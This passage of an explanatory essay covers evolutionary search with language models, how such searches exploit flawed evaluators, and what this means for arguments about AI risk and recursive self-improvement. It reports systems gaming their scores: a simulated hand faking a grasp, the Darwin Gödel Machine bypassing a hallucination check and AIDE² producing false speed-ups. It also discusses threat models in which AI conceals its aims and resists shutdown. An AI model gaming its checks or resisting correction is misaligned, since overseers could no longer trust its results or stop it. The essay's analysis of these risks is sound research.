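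An incomplete set of tests can leave a similar gap. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangles that can cover an n × n grid so that exactly one square in every row and column stays uncovered. Georgiev and colleagues asked in the prompt for a method that works for every n, but their evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, including the 2,112 rectangles needed for n = 2025, but performed erratically on other sizes. The prompt could affect what the model wrote, but only the score determined which programs survived.

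### Quantum codes with a distance of two

IBM's search for quantum codes shows how a score can steer a search towards cases where the score is least accurate. Early on, the search converged on codes with many logical qubits and a high estimated distance but a true distance of only 2, so an undetected error in two qubits could corrupt the stored information.

All these codes used the same polynomial twice. Each code divides its physical qubits into two halves and applies a set of checks. Each check tests whether an odd number of the qubits it covers have errors. One polynomial determines which qubits a check covers in the first half, and the other determines which it covers in the second. If the polynomials are identical, every check that covers a qubit also covers its counterpart in the other half. Errors on both qubits then cancel out in every check, so the code doesn't detect them. Cruz-Benito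 and colleagues proved that some of these pairs of errors must corrupt the stored information, which makes the distance exactly 2.

The estimator looked for small undetected errors by random sampling and reported the size of the smallest one it found as the code's distance. It could miss smaller errors, so its estimate was an upper limit. For one code with 144 physical and 32 logical qubits, it gave a distance of 14. That would make the figure of merit, kd²/n, 32 × 14² / 144, or about 43.6, compared with 12 for the gross code. The true distance is 2, which gives a figure of merit of about 0.9.

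The overestimates were worst for codes with many logical qubits, which the score favoured. But the estimator gave the correct distance for the gross code every time, so anyone who had tested it only on that famous example would have concluded that it was reliable.

Cruz-Benito and colleagues had expected some estimates to be exaggerated, so they added a filter. It treated any estimated distance up to 1.3 times the square root of the number of physical qubits as fully reliable. A code with 360 physical qubits passed with an estimated distance of 24, although its true distance was 2. The filter could not catch such cases because it relied on the estimates it was supposed to check.

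For the last two campaigns, the researchers added an exact distance calculation for the most promising codes. It can detect a distance of 2 in under a second, because it only has to find one undetected two-qubit error. The fourth campaign took 92 hours for 300 rounds, while the third took 21 hours for 500, though the fourth also searched more complicated polynomials. It found a code with 50 logical qubits in 288 physical ones and a confirmed distance of 8, for a figure of merit of 11.1.

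Even the exact distance was not enough to evaluate a code. The code that turned out to be two separate copies of the gross code does have a distance of 12, so the researchers needed another test to discover that it offered nothing new. That test checks whether a code splits into independent parts.

### Lucky programs

A score can also mislead because it varies from one test to the next. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for *scaffolds*, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine its replies. Each scaffold's score was its share of correct answers over three attempts at each of 30 questions from a mathematics competition.

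If 50 scaffolds are equally good and each answers any question correctly half the time, chance typically moves a result over 90 answers up or down by about 5 percentage points. The best of the 50 will usually score around 62%, and a search that picks it is selecting for luck. In the actual experiment, the scaffolds that the search methods selected lost more than 10% of their accuracy on the next year's questions. A simple hand-written scaffold, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5% and did better on the new questions than all the evolved ones.

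Luck does no such harm in a search for constructions. The programs in Beck and colleagues' experiments contained random steps, and the method never reran its stored program to check whether it would do as well again. That check was unnecessary because a packing is valid even if the program found it by luck.

Repeated tests reduce the effect of luck on a scaffold's score. Testing every scaffold often enough to reduce the typical error to half a percentage point would cost more than 20 times as much. Gideoni and colleagues instead suggest retesting only the best fifth, and comparing scaffolds by how often each would beat all the others in a single run. With these changes, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers. But retesting helps only with random errors, so an evaluator that counts an empty list as sorted will still do so every time.

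### Repairs and their limits

One way to deal with lasting errors is to ensure they can only lower a score. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the network problem by replacing the straight lines between points with a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to its right. Known theorems guarantee that these lines never pass below the true curve, so the area under them can be too large but never too small. With this change, the search converged on the correct answer.

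They took similar care with a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Their program counted only the small cells of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, although they estimate the true volume at 1.84. The best earlier candidate had a volume of about 1.77.

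Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it can narrow the search space. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, ordinary computer arithmetic cannot establish that a point lies exactly on a line. Georgiev and colleagues therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This excludes some possible solutions, because no whole-number grid can reproduce them.

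Other repairs each fix one flaw in the evaluator. After programs exploited flaws in the scoring for sums and differences of sets, Beck and colleagues added checks for duplicates, entries that were not whole numbers, and numbers too large for the computer to add correctly. On circle packing, their best sum exceeds the previous published record by less than one part in 100 million. They warn that at that level, the order of the computer's calculations can affect whether a packing counts as valid. In the function-guessing game, Georgiev and colleagues allowed the cheap model to answer only "yes" or "no". This stopped it from revealing the function, but many of its answers were wrong, and a better model would have cost too much because scoring one program took hundreds of calls.

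The most general safeguard is a second evaluator that the search loop never uses. It can be slower and stricter because it checks only a few finished candidates. In mathematics it can often be an exact proof that a construction is valid, so a flawed score may waste a run without leading to a false theorem. Practical software rarely allows such a complete check, so Google tested its data-centre rule on more recent workloads and had experts confirm its faster attention code. A second evaluator also loses some of its independence each time people use it to choose among results. If they run a hundred searches and keep the one that scores best on it, they are selecting for its errors too.

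## From evolved algorithms to AI risk: does achieving goals require planning?

Some of the best-known arguments that AI could endanger humanity apply only to systems that can plan. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity, and considers only systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or political strategy. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, which he calls *agentic planning*. Their models are good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the same conditions.

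By this definition, the game-playing program MuZero is an agentic planner because it learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves. A thermostat is not, and neither is a language model that writes a business plan on request but doesn't use it to choose its own actions. Planning matters to the argument because a planner may be able to work out that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective. If it can, and its objectives differ from what its designers intended, it has a reason to seek power and to resist anyone who tries to stop it.

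If danger requires planning, evidence that language models plan badly looks reassuring. Early models often failed simple puzzles, such as working out how to rearrange a stack of blocks. That evidence is dated, since Anthropic's agents have now carried out an explicit plan to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But evolutionary search gives a reason to doubt the reassurance even for a model that does plan badly. The argument has three premises:

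1. Variation and selection can reach hard goals although the outer loop has no plan.
2. Harm depends on what a system achieves, not on whether anything planned it.
3. Some of the goals that people worry about allow many cheap trials with informative scores.

If these are true, a system that plans poorly may still be able to reach such goals. Carlsmith could accept this, because he described the power-seeking argument as only one version of the worry.

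### Natural selection as a precedent

The idea that selection can do a designer's work is much older than AlphaEvolve, and writers on AI risk took it from biology. In *An Alien God* (2007), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that "Evolution has no foresight" and gives the human retina as an example. The light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerves that carry their signals, and the nerves leave a blind spot where they pass back through the retina. An engineer could turn the cells around and reroute the nerves at once. Natural selection can't, because an animal with only one change would be blind.

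Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) quantifies how slow biological evolution is. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach every member, where N is the population size and s is the advantage. For a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

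Natural selection produced eyes, wings and human brains, so a process can reach complex results without predicting anything. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that natural selection "sort-of reasons consequentially", but only through consequences that have actually happened.

It is less clear how far this applies to computers. A commenter on the post about evolution's slowness pointed out that even a very inefficient search may be worth running if each trial takes little enough computation. Yudkowsky thought genetic algorithms could design good programs of about 37 lines when the criteria for success were clear, but not much longer ones. FunSearch's functions are about that size, at most a few dozen lines. AlphaEvolve has evolved programs of hundreds of lines, but it uses a language model to generate mutations.

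Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls evolution a bad analogy for AI training. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what a generation has learned disappears when it dies, and selection only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. Pope was arguing against a forecast of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but the difference also matters for language-model-guided search. AlphaEvolve's language model starts with much of what earlier programmers learned and wrote down, and the database keeps successful programs intact. Natural selection therefore shows that complex results don't require foresight, but we can infer little from it about how fast a search on a computer can go.

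### How far ahead the model has to plan

The main objection to treating AlphaEvolve's results as success without planning is that the language model may predict what an edit will do, even though the outer loop has no plan. Those predictions could be responsible for the hardest steps. In FunSearch, every run that used random mutations instead of a language model stalled short of the full admissible set, which supports the objection.

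Newer systems give the model even more room to plan. According to *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve get each candidate from one or a few calls to a model, while newer ones use coding agents that keep much of the research history in long-running sessions. Such an agent could pursue a plan over many experiments, whereas AlphaEvolve's model had to fit any plan into a single edit.

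The reassurance depends on models being bad at long plans, though, and selection shortens the plans that a model needs. If a model gets each of 15 steps right half the time, independent sampling produces a fully correct plan about once in 32,768 attempts. Cumulative selection keeps the steps that work, so it needs only about 30 attempts at single steps. The model would almost always fail a test of long-range planning, yet the loop would reach the goal. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication program took 15 edits, and the set-up didn't require the model to foresee more than the next one.

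The successes of evolutionary search are therefore good evidence that a system can reach goals much further away than any of its parts can plan for, as long as the steps in between raise the score. They don't prove the original premise, that a system can reach hard goals with no foresight in any of its parts, but this weaker premise is enough to undermine the reassurance.

Carlsmith's condition also covers more than a language model's own ability to plan. Carlsmith allows an agentic planner to consist of many interacting systems, none of which is a planner by itself. A loop that tried actions in a simulator and carried out the best one would arguably qualify, even if its language model couldn't plan at all.

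### Harm that nothing planned

Natural selection is again the simplest example of harm without intent. An ichneumon wasp's sting paralyses a caterpillar, and the wasp's larvae then eat it alive. This behaviour spread because wasps that stung this way left more offspring and, as Yudkowsky points out, no designer chose its cruelty.

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems could do a lot of harm without seeking power, but expects people to contain that harm more easily. Such systems can do only as much damage as their existing power allows, and they won't try to keep that power when people intervene. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith also describes a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off electricity to one of two towns during certain storms. That could be very harmful, but the system doesn't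 hide the fault or resist the engineers who fix it.

This objection removes a good part of the case for catastrophe. Many accounts of how people might lose control of AI involve systems that anticipate intervention by their operators and act to prevent it, for example by concealing their aims. These accounts don't apply to a process that only keeps what has scored well, because it makes no predictions.

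Selection can still produce behaviour that resembles concealment or resource-seeking, provided the behaviour raises the score. Carlsmith describes a simulated hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to move so that it *looked* to the human as if it was grasping, because that was enough for a good rating. In another experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players on hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks and ramps in place before the seekers could use them, though neither team received rewards for controlling objects. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much planning these players did. Both experiments used training by reward, which adjusts one system rather than choosing among many, but it similarly favours whatever scores well.

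Carlsmith considers pathogens and computer viruses a closer analogy than contamination, though they too lack the relevant kind of agency. A bacterial population can become resistant to an antibiotic without any bacterium anticipating the drug, because the bacteria that survive it multiply. But a drug the population has never been exposed to usually still works. Similarly, an evolutionary search can be expected to get around a check only if the check affects the scores, whereas a planner could prepare for a check it had never encountered. Switching off the computers would also end an ordinary search, because no candidate has ever scored higher by preventing a shutdown.

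The distinction no longer holds if the search produces something that plans, as natural selection did when it produced people. Unlike a packing of circles, an evolved agent can have the wrong objectives. Carlsmith warns that choosing systems by their performance doesn't control which objectives they end up with. In a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, evolving creatures could hide from predators in trees. They became so attracted to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave.

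Carlsmith also sketches an argument that doesn't assume agency. If a system brings about a result in a wide range of complex circumstances, we might expect it to do so in new ones, including some where gaining power is how to get that result. Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger if the system plans, and weaker if the selection process also penalized visible power-seeking. For evolutionary search, it therefore matters whether the evaluator measures only a candidate's success or also how the candidate achieved it.

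### Which goals allow many trials

All of this assumes that many attempts can be made and scored, which isn't possible for many goals. A government can't introduce the same reform a thousand times and keep the best result. The effects of a new school curriculum may take a decade to appear. In a negotiation or a conflict, the other side learns from each failed attempt and adapts, so the next attempt faces a different problem. These are control problems in Demski's sense, where prediction helps most. Of the tasks Carlsmith lists as sources of power, political and military strategy are mostly problems of this kind.

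Selection can avoid some of these limits by using a simulator, as it did for Google's data-centre rule. But the result is only as good as the simulator, and nobody has an accurate simulator of a national election or a war.

A search can also work on a part of the goal that allows repeated tests. Engineers can test a thousand versions of a company's software, for example, even though nobody can found the company a thousand times. Engineering and scientific research, which are also on Carlsmith's list, contain many such parts. Choosing the parts and fitting them together would still take foresight from a person or another system. Evolutionary search is therefore less likely to replace somebody's plan than to make it much more powerful.

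### AI research as a test case

AI research is the most important of these parts, because success there could improve the models that propose the changes. It also suits the method unusually well, because a computer can measure how long a training run takes and how large a model's *loss* (the error of its predictions) is without anyone having to judge the result. Novikov and colleagues had an early success when a faster kernel that AlphaEvolve found cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

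In Andrej Karpathy's public project autoresearch, a coding agent repeatedly edits the one file that trains a small language model. Each version trains the model for five minutes and is scored on how well the model then predicts text held back from training. One machine can test up to 288 versions a day. The outer loop of this search starts with no lookahead, but *Large Discovery Models* (2026) adds some. The language model picks out adjustable features of the program, such as its width and depth, and a separate predictive model helps choose which settings to test in a five-minute run.

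Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried evolutionary search on two problems. Language models proposed research ideas, and an automated system turned each idea into code and ran the experiment. The first problem was to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The second was to find a better way to further train a model that had already learned to predict text. The search found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. It reached both results within ten rounds.

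These gains are relative to the researchers' starting recipes, not to the best results of human experts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a longer account of the same experiments, reports that evolutionary search also beat independent sampling with the same number of samples, so some of the gain came from building on earlier results. Si and colleagues also tried using the results to train the model that proposed the ideas. Its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it converged on simple ones.

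Trials take more compute as the models grow. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), every trial is a complete round of further training for a model with 30 billion parameters, so the loop can't rely on low-compute retries. Researchers can test ideas on small models first, but a change that helps a small model over five minutes of training may not help a large one over several months. At that scale, a good prediction of which idea will work is far more useful than in the search for a cap set.

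### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more ambitious approach lets a system edit the program that does the editing. In the 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test, so it relies on selection instead of the strictest kind of foresight.

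This system evolves coding agents by changing the program that gives the language model its tools and instructions. The first agent could only run commands and view or edit whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies the records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version attempts a set of tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

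Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two collections of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They then tested the best agents with other language models and on tasks from the collection that the search had not used.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
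| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gain on Polyglot shrank from 24 percentage points to 16.5 on the full collection, as one would expect if selection had partly favoured agents that were lucky or suited to the particular tasks in the search. But most of the gain remained, and the best SWE-bench agent helped a newer language model even more than the one it had evolved with. The changes were ordinary engineering and included letting agents view selected lines of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

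Two comparisons test why the system improved. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so any improvement in later agents' editing went unused. Progress soon slowed, which suggests that better editing contributed to the full system's gains. In the second, the system had no archive and always edited its latest working version. It did worse, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for keeping a varied archive. But this version also kept changes that lowered the score, so it lacked selection as well as variety, and the comparison doesn't show that an archive beats hill climbing. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent did include two drops in score, which hill climbing would have rejected.

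Each round involved some foresight, because the agent diagnosed its own failures before proposing a feature, but no part of the system planned the series of features. The system still became much better at programming, which fits the argument that a system can go further than its parts can plan. However, the language model itself never changed, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues also didn't let the agents alter the rules for choosing parents.

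Later systems have loosened these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates agents partly by their descendants, bringing it closer to selecting for future potential. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making changes in Hyperagents can itself be changed.

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) changes the language model itself. An evolutionary search looks for good ways to divide a task among several copies of the model, and the model then trains on records of that work. After two cycles, a 27-billion-parameter model performed 1.2 to 1.6 times as well per generated token on four open-ended benchmarks. The model also scores the candidates, which lets the method work where no automatic check exists, but the search may favour candidates that the model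 wrongly scores highly.

### Loops that cheat, and people who still steer

Several of these systems have also found ways to raise their scores without doing what people wanted. The technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"), reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine bypassed a check for hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. AIDE², a system from the company Weco, spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years, but it also produced false speed-ups. People who look only at the score would see an improvement, whether the language model recognized these shortcuts or selection simply kept them.

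卡皮巴拉在硅谷 finds that hidden tests and private scoring work better against such cheating than instructions in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and recorded every change. They found no sign of harmful behaviour, but warned that a loop could worsen problems over successive generations if its benchmarks leave out safety.

AI companies increasingly credit AI with speeding up their own research. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, so it is unclear how much evolutionary search contributed. Axios' *AI's architects say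 the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Discovery Loop, a company backed by Google, plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures.

Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement, and names feedback quality as one of the main constraints. In the systems that 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 examined, people still set the goals, evaluations and budgets. A language model that took over those decisions would have to judge which goals were worth pursuing and which scores to optimize to reach them, and a model that plans badly would probably judge these badly too.
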